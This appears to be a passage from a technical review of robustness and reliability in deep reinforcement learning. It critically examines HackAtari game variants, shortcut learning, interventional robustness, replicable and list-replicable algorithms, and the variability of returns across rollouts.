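The source code of the games is proprietary, so researchers can't simply rewrite the rules. They can overwrite the memory in which a running game stores positions, speeds and colours. HackAtari, the software that Blüml and colleagues used, works this way. The first version, presented in *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 on over 33 games. Three examples show how much the changes differ in kind:

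- In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the computer moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball. HackAtari reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is travelling towards the agent, the software keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still.
- In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and earns a point per crossing. The variant stops all the cars and moves some of them to fixed positions.
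- In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens, with shields for protection. Two variants move the shields to the right, one by a single pixel and the other by three. Blüml and colleagues note that people often don't notice.

### The tests and the scores

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from screen images: DQN, three algorithms that build on it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. They also tested several agents that receive information about the objects on the screen. Most agents came from public collections, and most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. The tests covered 17 games, or 12 for C51. The paper's appendix lists 32 variants, though the paper gives the number as 30 in one place.

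Each score comes from 30 episodes, ten for each of three seeds. Blüml and colleagues call the seeds "evaluation seeds" in one place and refer to "seeded trained agents" in another. They trained PPO themselves with three seeds, but for some downloaded agents they may have tested a single policy with three different seeds.

The table gives interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) with 95% confidence intervals. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

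| | PPO | MDQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 18 (14 to 19) | 20 (18 to 20) | 9 (7 to 11) | −15 (−18 to −10) |
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 (−17 to −13) | −16 (−18 to −12) | 6 (1 to 10) | −12 (−17 to −6) |
| Freeway, original | 31 (30 to 31) | 34 (33 to 34) | 33 (33 to 33) | 18 (12 to 22) |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 7.6 (0 to 20) | 0.4 (0 to 1) | 35 (29 to 38) | 36 (32 to 39) |
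| Space Invaders, original | 1,406 (1,179 to 1,668) | 6,183 (3,195 to 10,738) | 11,514 (5,439 to 19,878) | 238 (148 to 338) |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | 1,533 (1,320 to 1,725) | 2,863 (1,983 to 6,178) | 10,415 (6,222 to 15,419) | Not tested |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,158 (919 to 1,385) | 820 (578 to 1,344) | 8,252 (4,306 to 13,849) | 287 (175 to 436) |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of a player that presses buttons at random. If M is the agent's score and R the random player's, the change in performance is:

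[(M_altered − R_altered) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent is no better than random. With the opponent standing still in Pong, the change was −85% for PPO, −89% for MDQN and −10% for IMPALA. In Space Invaders, moving the shields by three pixels led to a change of −89% for MDQN and −19% for PPO, though PPO's two intervals overlap. The most striking case in that game was DQN, whose score fell from 4,173 (2,305 to 7,020) to 1,314 (949 to 2,302) after a shift of one pixel, a change of −70%.

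Every algorithm's average fell across the full set of variants. PPO's raw score dropped on 26 of the 32 variants and IMPALA's on 25. SCoBots, agents that convert the screen into a list of objects and choose actions with decision trees, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. IMPALA's average on the altered games stayed above expert human level, but the expert scores come from the original games, so the comparison doesn't show that IMPALA beat experts at the altered ones. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 variants that people played.

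SCoBots' small drop needs the same caution as any robustness figure without an average return, because an agent with a low score has few points to lose. On the original Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, the two agents that work from lists of objects, including SCoBots, scored 38 and 21, and their scores stayed the same when the ball and paddle turned red. PPO fell from 391 to 4, but its original score was much higher. An agent can still score high and cope with new colours. One of the agents that receive simplified pictures of the objects scored 371 on the original and 390 on the recoloured version.

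### Shortcut learning

Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a superficial pattern in its training data that no longer holds in a new situation. The opponent in Pong provides such a pattern because its paddle follows the ball up and down, which makes the paddle's height a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues build on found that agents use the opponent's position to decide where to move their own paddle. The agents return the ball as long as the opponent keeps following it.

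Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a decision, do not reveal this shortcut. They highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. The shortcut shows up only when someone breaks the link between the ball's position and the opponent's.

The drop with a motionless opponent fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The agents never saw the opponent stand still during training while the ball flew away from it, and a neural network may respond badly to any unfamiliar image. A more convincing test would place the opponent at a chosen height and check whether the agent's paddle goes to the matching wrong place.

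*HackAtari* connects shortcut learning with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns to pursue something other than the intended goal. In Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to guide a mother kangaroo to her joey but can also earn points by punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize punching. One variant removes the monkeys and falling coconuts, so the mother can walk to the joey safely. On this variant, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, and no algorithm that learned from images scored more than 81.

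In Freeway, the agents may have learned to wait for a gap between moving cars. A policy that waits for a stopped car to pass would wait until the end of the game. But another variant with stopped cars, labelled "stop all cars edge", gave nearly opposite results. PPO improved from 31 to 39, while IMPALA, which had no trouble with the first variant, dropped from 33 to 11. With only one of these variants in the study, a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of the two algorithms.

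### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to check that the altered games were easier. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one altered version for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128, or eight or nine for each of 15 games.

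Average human scores rose on 13 of the games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variant replaced two banks with police cars, and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant had a new maze. In the variant of River Raid, a flying game, players could shoot only in unavoidable situations. The average human score rose from 2,407 (1,428 to 3,584) to 13,223 (8,391 to 18,407), while PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 933.

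The contrast is real, but the study exaggerates it. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did worse on them, so the set is not a fair sample of changes. The human study left out "Stop all cars edge", where PPO and MDQN improved, and a variant of the shooting game Star Gunner with motionless enemies, where DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000. Agents sometimes did much better on easier games, but usually they didn't.

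People also played the original game first, so some of their improvement may be practice. They could keep learning during the altered game, or "adapt" in the terms of *Algorithmic Robustness*, while the agents' policies were frozen. The information page for Freeway also told players that all the cars had stopped.

Finally, the people tested were beginners, so they had little skill to lose. In Boxing, they scored −2.75 (−5 to 0) on the original, which is below the random player's 1.5, and −0.93 (−7 to 6) when their boxer turned red. By the formula above this is an improvement of about 53%, but it doesn't show whether people can cope with a new colour. PPO, by contrast, could play the original game, scoring 99, and fell to −1 on the same variant.

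Whether or not the comparison with agents is fair, the human scores show that better scores were possible on the altered games, so the agents' drops were avoidable. People averaged 2,431 in Kangaroo without the dangers, where the agents scored almost nothing. In Seaquest, a submarine game, people averaged 12,192 with the enemies removed, while PPO fell from 1,836 to 0. People did slightly worse than before in the altered Bank Heist, but they still scored 242, while all five image-based algorithms tested on that variant scored 0.

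### Small changes and different tasks

To tell slight changes from large ones in games like these, it is more useful to check whether a good strategy for the original game would still be good in the altered one than to measure the formal distance between transition probabilities. That distance can't separate the two kinds of change in such games.

The shifted shields pass this test easily. An Atari screen is 160 pixels wide and PPO's input is 84 pixels wide, so shifting the shields by one pixel moves them about half a pixel in PPO's input. New colours also pass, because they don't change the rules. So does a Pong opponent that stands still, because following the ball and hitting it with the paddle works at least as well against it.

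Stopping the cars in Freeway is a large change, even though the new game looks easy to people. Every car behaves differently than before, and timing, the main skill in the original, no longer matters. Removing the enemies from Kangaroo and Seaquest is a larger change, because the agent loses a source of points and has to score in another way. A lower score in those two games is evidence of a narrow strategy, and perhaps of the wrong goal, but not of fragility under slight change.

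Some variants also change the scoring. In one version of River Raid, shooting a fuel depot loses the player 80 points instead of earning 20. PPO's score fell by 51%, but the random player's fell by 44%, so much of PPO's loss probably comes from the new scoring. In one version of Asterix, the random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063, and people's rose from 1,358 to 20,384. Blüml and colleagues' formula subtracts the random score but doesn't correct for a change in what each object is worth, so people's improvement looks more impressive than it was.

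Minor changes provide the best evidence of a lack of robustness, but that evidence is mixed. All six algorithms lost everything in Boxing when their boxer turned red. With new colours in River Raid, all five tested algorithms scored lower than a random player. By contrast, PPO played Breakout as well as ever when all the bricks were red, and it coped with a one-pixel shift of the shields in Space Invaders.

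PPO received grey images, so a change of colour reached it only as a change in brightness. A red boxer that a person sees at once may stand out much less in grey. Some of the failures in the colour tests could therefore be due to poor visibility rather than a learned shortcut. A robot that failed under new lighting would have a robustness problem in either case.

### Attempts to repair and extend the results

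Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the fragility to how agents receive positions. Most object-based agents get each object's coordinates on the screen. In Asterix, a cauldron just to the right of the player therefore has different coordinates depending on where the player is, and the agent has to learn the same response many times. Derstroff and colleagues instead subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object.

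The same type of network was trained on 13 games with five seeds, using either screen coordinates or relative positions as input. On HackAtari variants the agents had never seen, those using screen coordinates lost 30% of their score, and those using relative positions lost 4%. The relative-position agents also played the original games about twice as well, so their smaller loss didn't come from a lower starting score.

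If an entire scene moves sideways, relative positions stay the same, so the policy necessarily responds as before. This guarantee wouldn't cover the shields in Space Invaders, which move while everything else stays put. The agents also got object positions from the game's memory, so changes in colour wouldn't affect them, but it is unclear how well they would perform with a camera.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Editing the original games' memory mostly removes or freezes things. It can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, for example, because the game doesn't store their positions in memory. The rewritten games let Delfosse and colleagues move the ladders, redraw characters or turn bonuses into penalties. They trained PPO on 15 unmodified games with three seeds. The policies mostly did worse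 on the modified versions and rarely did better.

This extends the 2025 finding to more kinds of change, but it isn't independent confirmation, since the two teams share several members. Delfosse and colleagues also mention that policies don't transfer directly between the original games and their rewritten versions, because of minor differences in implementation. This failure is more telling because nobody intended those differences as a robustness test.

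### Agents from different seeds

The same average drop can occur when all the policies that an algorithm produces share a weakness or when some cope and others fail, as with the A2C policies on the long pole. Blüml and colleagues pool the episodes from their three seeds and don't give separate scores for each seed.

PPO's score of 7.6 in Freeway with stopped cars, with an interval from 0 to 20, may mean that one of its three policies worked and the other two failed completely. The interquartile mean of 30 episodes is usually calculated by dropping the seven lowest and seven highest scores and averaging the other 16. If one policy made about 40 crossings in each of its ten episodes and the other two made none, three of those 16 scores would be about 40, and the mean would be about 7.5. A score of 40 is realistic, since PPO averaged 39 in the other variant with stopped cars. But the mean could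 be the same if every policy got stuck in two-thirds of its episodes, so the score can't confirm that the policies differed.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide better evidence because they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. They changed the colour of the bricks in Breakout and tested every agent for ten episodes, at intervals throughout training. They measured the change in average reward as a fraction of the original reward:

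Δr = (r_perturbed − r_unaltered) / r_unaltered

During training, Δr approached −1, a nearly complete failure, for DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, but stayed close to 0 for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

Beylier and colleagues report these results by algorithm, but because no agent's result can fall below −1, an average near that limit also gives information about individual agents. If ten agents average −0.95, for instance, at most one of them can have kept half of its reward. An average near −1 therefore means that almost all the DQN agents lost nearly all their reward. An average near 0 is less informative, because one agent's gain can offset another's loss.

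Beylier and colleagues found further evidence for this by using importance maps to estimate how much each network's decisions depended on each object. The bricks accounted for about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% in A2C and PPO. In all four games examined, agents trained with the same algorithm had much more similar profiles than agents trained with different ones. In this case, the weakness came mainly from the algorithm, so training with a different random seed would not have helped.

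However, "algorithm" has to include the settings. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, DQN's score rose from 123 (85 to 178) to 144 (91 to 215). Their DQN agents came from a different code base and were trained differently, and the new brick colours may have differed too. The collapse that Beylier and colleagues found is consistent across their seeds, but it doesn't occur in every version of DQN.

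Three agents are too few to show how often training on a single game produces a robust one. If all three fail, up to 63% of training runs could still produce a robust agent, at 95% confidence. If all ten fail, the upper limit is 26%. The general finding that agents do worse on altered games is much better supported, because it is based on many games and algorithms. Comparing seeds is getting faster. In the rewritten games, PPO can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on one graphics processor when it receives object positions instead of images, so training 30 agents for one game would take less than nine hours.

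## Whether repeated training produces the same policy

Two training runs can end with the same score and still produce policies that act differently. One cart-pole policy might make constant small corrections while another lets the pole lean further before pushing back, and both would score 500. Measuring how much returns vary across runs would not reveal this difference in behavior. The difference matters to anyone who retrains a system that people or other software already depend on. A self-driving car that handles a junction differently after a routine update will surprise its owner even if it is just as safe on average.

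### Interventional robustness

*Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) compares the actions of policies instead of their scores. It defines interventional robustness as the degree to which an algorithm produces policies that choose similar actions in altered states when training is repeated with incidental differences, such as a different random seed. An intervention alters a state by changing one or more variables of the game at a single moment, for example by removing a shield in Space Invaders.

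For each algorithm and game, they trained eleven agents. One agent played the game, and the researchers picked 30 moments at random from its play. They applied every alteration to each of these 30 states and recorded which action each of the other ten agents would take. The agreement in one state is:

R = 1 − JSD / log₂(N)

N is the number of agents, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a group of probability distributions differ from one another. When every agent picks one action with certainty, JSD equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents that pick each action. If all ten agents move left, JSD is 0 and R is 1. If eight move left and two shoot, JSD is 0.72 and R is 0.78. An even split between two actions gives an R of 0.70, so R can look fairly high even when the agents disagree a lot.

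R reaches 0 only if ten agents choose ten different actions, which is impossible in a game with fewer than ten actions. The standard version of Breakout has four actions, Space Invaders has six, and Amidar, a maze game, has ten. Ten agents that chose actions at random would therefore average an R of about 0.47 in Breakout, 0.35 in Space Invaders and 0.23 in Amidar. These baselines are calculated here from the formula. After only 50,000 frames of training, Rainbow's agents had almost exactly these values in the altered states.

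### Eight algorithms in three games

Avery and colleagues used 70 alterations in Amidar, 39 in Breakout and 88 in Space Invaders. Most alterations moved, added or removed objects, and a person could easily have kept playing. The table gives the average R after 10 million frames of training, first in the original states and then in the altered ones. VQN and VSARSA are simpler relatives of DQN.

| | Amidar | Breakout | Space Invaders |
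|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| PPO | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| DQN | 0.33 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.36 |
| Double DQN | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.49 → 0.42 |
| C51 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.47 |
| Rainbow | 0.32 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.64 |
| VQN | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.81 → 0.94 |
| VSARSA | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
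| Random button presses | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

High performance did not imply high agreement. The algorithms whose agents agreed most, VQN and VSARSA, had consistently low scores. In Space Invaders, DQN played well but its agents often disagreed, while Rainbow combined a fairly high score with fairly high agreement. Even Rainbow's agreement of 0.64 is lower than it would be if its agents split evenly between two buttons.

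Agents can also agree because they have learned very little. After 50,000 frames, the DQN, Double DQN and C51 agents had R values of at least 0.99 in all three games because they kept pressing the same default button. Their agreement fell as they learned to play. An R value should therefore be reported with a score, as should a measure of robustness or reliability.

PPO's agents agreed in the altered states about as often as random players would, but this doesn't prove that they had learned ten different strategies. PPO's policies choose actions partly at random, and the procedure compares sampled actions, so even ten identical copies of a policy that chose between two buttons with equal probability would average only about 0.72. PPO also scored poorly in these tests, so its agents may have learned too little to favor any action strongly.

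Different actions can also serve the same strategy. When the ball in Breakout is far away, moving the paddle now or a moment later may make no difference. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that policies could share a strategy and still differ in individual actions, but they consider this implausible and leave it for later work to check. Until someone checks, a low R is stronger evidence that agents choose different actions than that they follow different strategies.

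### Why agreement may break down in altered states

Training mainly shapes how an agent acts in the states it visits. One Space Invaders agent may learn to hide under a shield, while another memorises where the shield usually appears on the screen. They act alike until someone moves the shield. Testing agents in altered states can therefore reveal differences that are not visible in ordinary play.

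The results support this idea only in part. In Space Invaders, agreement was lower in the altered states for five of the eight algorithms. In Breakout the algorithms were evenly divided, and in Amidar agreement rose for most of them, including a large rise for DQN. Policies that agree in normal play therefore don't necessarily disagree more after an alteration, perhaps because some networks default to the same action in unfamiliar states.

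Avery and colleagues call this property robustness because it concerns how well an algorithm's output withstands incidental changes in training. It is a form of reliability across training runs, measured by actions instead of returns. R compares agents with one another in the same altered state and does not measure whether any agent's score falls after the change. The three policies from algorithm A, which all do badly on the longer pole, would have an R of 1 there if they took exactly the same actions.

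*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for both high return and similar behaviour across runs, and measures the divergence between policies only in the states those policies visit. This is sensible for a system that will stay in familiar conditions, but it makes algorithms harder to compare, because each algorithm's policies are evaluated in the different states they visit.

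### The same policy from fresh data

Replicability requires repeated training to produce exactly the same policy, not just similar behaviour. The algorithm's own random choices are held fixed across runs, while the environment produces new data in each one. Haridevan and colleagues obtained identical policies, but did so by fixing the environment's seed as well as the algorithm's.

Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed the formal definition in 2022 for learning from samples. An algorithm 𝒜 is ρ-replicable if

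Pr[𝒜(S₁; r) ≠ 𝒜(S₂; r)] ≤ ρ

S₁ and S₂ are the data that two runs collect, and r stands for the random choices they share, such as the starting policy. With ρ = 0.05, two runs that share r produce different policies at most 5% of the time.

Replicability does not guarantee reliability across seeds, because the runs share r. Even algorithm B, whose seeds lead to very different scores, would be perfectly replicable if its policy depended only on the seed and not on chance events in the environment. The replicable algorithms described below are separately guaranteed to produce a policy whose return is usually within a chosen distance ε of the best possible, which keeps the returns from different seeds close together.

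Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first provably replicable algorithms for control problems. They illustrate the need for such algorithms with a small grid that has two goals. Two runs of a standard algorithm produced one policy that was more likely to reach the left goal and another that was more likely to reach the right one.

Their main tool is a rounding method from Impagliazzo and colleagues. Suppose two runs estimate the same quantity as 0.534 and 0.541. Each run rounds its estimate to the nearest point on a grid with spacing 0.1, and the shared random numbers determine where the grid starts. The runs get the same answer unless a boundary between two rounding intervals falls between 0.534 and 0.541, which has probability 0.007 / 0.1, or 7%. Rounding moves each estimate by at most 0.05. A coarser grid would make agreement more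 likely but the estimates less accurate.

The grid's starting point must be random. With a fixed grid, the true value might lie exactly on a boundary, and two runs would then give different results about half the time, however much data they used. A random grid can still place a boundary too close to the true value, but this happens only occasionally for any given environment.

Eaton and colleagues apply this rounding to value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that may follow it. If every rounded number is the same in two runs, both produce the same final policy. The algorithm must be able to sample outcomes for any state and action.

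Getting the same policy from two runs is harder when the agent has to explore, because a small early difference can lead the runs to different states. Eaton and colleagues therefore adapted R-max, an algorithm that treats an action as maximally rewarding until the agent has tried it often enough to measure its effects. If the threshold were exactly 100 tries, one run might reach 101 and another 99, and they would follow different policies. The replicable version draws the threshold at random from a range and uses the same draw in both runs, so the threshold rarely falls between their two counts.

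### What replicability costs

The number of samples the original R-max needs grows roughly as S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. In the replicable version, it grows as S⁷A⁷. For 10 states and 2 actions, S²A is 200 and S⁷A⁷ is 1.28 billion, before any other factors are included.

Many of these extra samples turned out to be unnecessary. *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a replicable algorithm that explores with about S²A samples when attempts are short. This result implies that exploration is not a significant obstacle to replicability, at least in tasks with few enough states to list.

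*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) extended replicability to tasks with too many states to list. It assumes that a known set of features describes each state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The value of an action under any policy is then a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm estimates the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and rounds them to a random grid shared between runs. The penalty ensures that the regression has a single best solution, so two runs with enough data get nearly the same weights before rounding.

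The table shows how the data requirements grow, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an attempt, and k is the number of representative state-action pairs the linear algorithm samples from.

| Algorithm | Source of data | Growth in the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Eaton and colleagues, 2023 | Samples on request | S²A² / (ε²ρ²) for each state and action |
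| R-max, Eaton and colleagues, 2023 | Exploration | S⁷A⁷H⁶ / (ε⁵ρ²) + S²A²H¹⁰ / ε¹⁰ |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Exploration, short attempts | S²A, with other factors omitted |
| Linear, Eaton and colleagues, 2025 | Samples on request | d⁶k³H²³ / (ε⁸ρ²) |
| Linear, Eaton and colleagues, 2025 | Exploration | d⁵⁶H⁶² / (ε⁴⁴ρ²) attempts |

The result in the last row proves that replicable exploration is possible with a polynomial amount of data, but the bound is too large to use in planning an experiment. With only two features, d⁵⁶ is about 72 quadrillion. In most rows, the amount of data needed also rises with 1/ρ², so halving the permitted rate of disagreement takes four times as much data.

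In 2023, Eaton and colleagues ran replicable value iteration 150 times on their grid. It produced identical value functions often enough to meet the target of ρ = 0.2, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the theory requires.

In a 2025 experiment, a linear method was trained 100 times on different random portions of an existing cart-pole dataset. A fraction of the data was enough for the runs to produce exactly the same weights. Runs that produced the same weights also tended to have high returns, which suggests that failure to replicate can be a sign that the algorithm hasn't fitted the values well.

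They also tried rounding on neural networks, where no proof applies. They trained a relative of DQN called PQN on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, with 15 runs per version, and rounded the networks' estimates of each action's value. Rounding made the policies agree more often on states recorded from expert play. But in Breakout, rounding alone lowered the return because the policies agreed on bad actions. Combining rounding with regularisation, which discourages extreme network weights, kept the higher agreement with no clear loss of return, and regularisation alone did not achieve this.

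### From a stable planner to a repeatable policy

Even when the environment never changes, each training run produces slightly different estimates of it. One run may estimate that an action succeeds 52% of the time, and another 49%. Each set of estimates describes an environment similar to the real one, so repeated training amounts to planning in slightly different environments. A planner whose choice of policy is robust to these small differences will produce the same policy every time, which makes it reliable across runs.

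Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, build a planner that goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one whose estimated value is within a tolerance of the highest. An ordinary planner takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose action 1 is worse than action 2 by 0.01, and a run's estimate of this gap can be wrong by up to 0.04. The estimated gap then lies between −0.03 and 0.05. Some runs will rate action 1 higher and others action 2, so an ordinary planner will choose different actions in different runs. With a tolerance of 0.1, every run takes action 1, even though it is 0.01 worse than action 2.

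Even with the tolerance, runs can disagree about an action when the gap between it and the best action is close to the tolerance. If action 1 is worse by 0.09, estimates of the gap range from 0.05 to 0.13, so some runs will find that action 1 is within the tolerance and take it, while others will reject it.

| True gap | Estimated gap | Highest estimate | First action within 0.1 of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
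| 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | Varies between runs | Always action 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 | Always action 2 | Varies between runs |
| 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 | Always action 2 | Always action 2 |

An ordinary planner is unreliable when the true gap is within 0.04 of zero, and the tolerant planner when it is within 0.04 of the tolerance. Nearly equal actions are common in practice, so the tolerance may help even if nobody chooses it carefully. But for any fixed tolerance, some environment has a gap close enough to it to make the tolerant planner unreliable.

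Zhang and colleagues therefore draw the tolerance at random. For a single gap, the unlucky tolerances cover an interval at most 0.08 wide, so a tolerance drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.8 falls there at most 10% of the time. However, a tolerance near 0.8 could let the planner accept a much worse action. Reducing the error from 0.04 to 0.004 would let the planner draw between 0 and 0.08 with the same 10% risk, but it would typically take about a hundred times as much data, since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

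The same argument works over many steps. If two models' transition probabilities differ by at most ε₀ in L1 distance, and each reward is between 0 and 1, the best achievable values over H steps differ by at most H²ε₀, so an estimated gap between two values can be wrong by at most 2H²ε₀. If the tolerance τ differs from every true gap by more than 2H²ε₀, every run produces the same policy. That policy's return is at most τH + 2H²ε₀ below the best possible, because the planner may give up as much as τ at each step.

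This kind of robustness is a property of the planner, and the policy it produces may still be as fragile as the optimal controller in Doyle's example. Eaton and colleagues (2023) describe their work as orthogonal to research on policies designed for the worst case, since those policies don't have to be replicable.

Planning for the worst case can make the choice of action depend on small differences in estimates. In the earlier example of a machine with a fast and a slow action, a robust planner chooses the fast action if its failure probability can rise to at most 12%, and the slow one if it can rise to 13%. If one run estimated this limit from data as 12% and another as 13%, the two would choose different actions.

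### A short list of policies

Unless training runs share random numbers, an algorithm generally cannot guarantee that they produce the same policy. In a series of environments where action 1 gradually changes from clearly worse than action 2 to clearly better, a good algorithm almost always picks action 2 at one end and action 1 at the other. With limited data, the probability of picking action 1 rises smoothly in between, so in some environment it must be one half, and repeated runs there will not reliably pick the same action.

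Zhang and colleagues apply list replicability to reinforcement learning, which allows an algorithm a few possible final policies. An algorithm is weakly k-list replicable if, for every environment, some list of k policies contains its final policy with high probability. The runs need not share a seed. By contrast, a ρ-replicable algorithm may produce a different policy for every seed, so its list could be enormous.

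The tolerant planner produces a short list of policies. As the tolerance increases from zero, the policy changes only when the tolerance passes one of the true gaps. There are at most SAH gaps, so there are at most SAH + 1 policies, unless the tolerance is too close to a gap. Two runs that use the same randomly drawn tolerance will usually produce the same policy, so the method can also provide replicability in the earlier sense.

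That count assumes that the algorithm can sample any state on request. When the agent has to explore, some states are too hard to reach often enough to estimate well. Zhang and colleagues use another random threshold to choose which states the algorithm ignores, and the list grows to the order of S²AH² policies. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a list much shorter than SAH/3 when attempts are long and the permitted error is small.

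Strong list replicability also covers the sequence of policies that the algorithm tries during training. This is useful in a clinical trial, where those intermediate policies determine patients' treatments. The list then grows to the order of S³AH³. In both cases the amount of data needed is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For ordinary algorithms it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so achieving a very small failure rate requires much more data with list replicability.

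### Testing the tolerance

Zhang and colleagues first counted the different policies that repeated runs produced in a chain of eight steps. At each step, one action succeeds with probability 0.52 and the other with 0.48, and a single failure ends the attempt without a reward. Each run estimated these probabilities from 40 samples per action. Over 500 runs, the ordinary planner produced 168 of the 256 possible policies. With a tolerance of 0.03, the number fell to 12.

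The test makes the method look better than it is, because the better action always comes first in the fixed order. If the order were reversed, a large tolerance would make the runs agree on the worse action. The chance of completing the chain would fall from 0.52⁸, or 0.53%, to 0.48⁸, or 0.28%. This loss is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is almost half of the achievable return. A tolerance of 0.03 is larger than the value at any of the first three steps, so at those steps the planner would accept even an action that always failed.

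A test on a five-by-five grid did not have this favourable order, because the better action alternated from square to square. Over 500 runs, the number of different policies fell from 465 with the ordinary planner to 56 with a tolerance of 0.02. The routes from start to goal became even more uniform, with the share of runs that followed the most common route rising from 9.2% to 89.0%. Policies can differ in squares that the agent never enters, so a count of policies exaggerates the differences that a user would see.

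Zhang and colleagues then added the tolerance to three practical algorithms: DQN on cart-pole, Double DQN on Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and tabular Q-learning on MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley). They describe 25 runs of each experiment, although they list 50 for cart-pole in their appendix. Larger tolerances made performance steadier across runs but lowered the average return.

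The largest tolerance tested on cart-pole was 0.5. A single wrong push usually lowers the return only slightly, because the next push can correct it, so a tolerance this large can allow many wrong pushes. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.5 at every step adds up to 50, about half of the maximum discounted return of 99.34. The experiments measured the spread of returns and did not count identical policies. They are evidence that a tolerance can make returns more reliable across training runs, but don't show that the runs learned the same behaviour.

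One further result seems to be an exception to the trade-off. On the Atari game NameThisGame, the BTR algorithm scored more than 10% higher with a tolerance added, in a test with five seeds. The tolerance shrank during training from 0.4 to about 0.007 after a million steps, so the final policy was practically an ordinary one that takes the action with the highest estimate. The printed formula also selects the highest-valued action within the tolerance, which is always the action BTR would have taken anyway. Either the formula contains a mistake or the improvement has another cause, such as luck with five seeds.

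## Variation between attempts by one policy, and its link to changed environments

Even in a fixed environment, a finished policy's returns can vary from one attempt to the next. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) uses the term "policy reproducibility" for the spread of a policy's returns over many rollouts, which is the same property as reliability across rollouts.

Flageat and colleagues give the example of a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. Another makes a slightly plainer breakfast every day. The two policies can have the same average return, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second.

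This choice arises only if the spread depends on the policy. If the only randomness is constant noise in the sensor that measures rewards, every policy has the same spread. But a random starting position can disrupt one policy much more than another.

Flageat and colleagues distinguish reproducibility from robustness. They measure reproducibility under the same noise as in training, whereas a robust policy has to keep performing under a different kind of uncertainty from the one it trained with. A noisy sensor therefore tests robustness only if it was absent during training; otherwise it is part of the nominal environment.

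### The lower confidence bound

The spread can be measured with the standard deviation or the IQR, but Flageat and colleagues prefer the median absolute deviation (MAD), because a few extreme attempts hardly affect it. It is the median distance of the returns R from their own median:

MAD = median(|R − median(R)|)

To compare policies that differ in both average and spread, they use the lower confidence bound (LCB):

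LCB = P − ασ

P is the average return, σ is the spread, and the user chooses the number α. With α = 0, only the average counts. The name is slightly misleading, because a statistical confidence bound on an average moves closer to the average as data accumulate, while this one does not, since extra rollouts don't make a policy steadier.

Suppose a risky policy scores 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 90 and its standard deviation is 30. A steady policy has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. With α = 1, the bound is 60 for the risky policy and 75 for the steady one. The steady policy has the higher bound whenever α is above 0.4.

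The MAD gives the opposite result. The risky policy's median is 100 and nine attempts in ten score exactly that, so its MAD is 0 and its bound stays at 90 for every α. Its IQR is also 0. Flageat and colleagues prefer the MAD, but it would also fail to reveal the failures in their own breakfast robot example if the good breakfasts are all much alike, because burning 15% of breakfasts would then barely change it.

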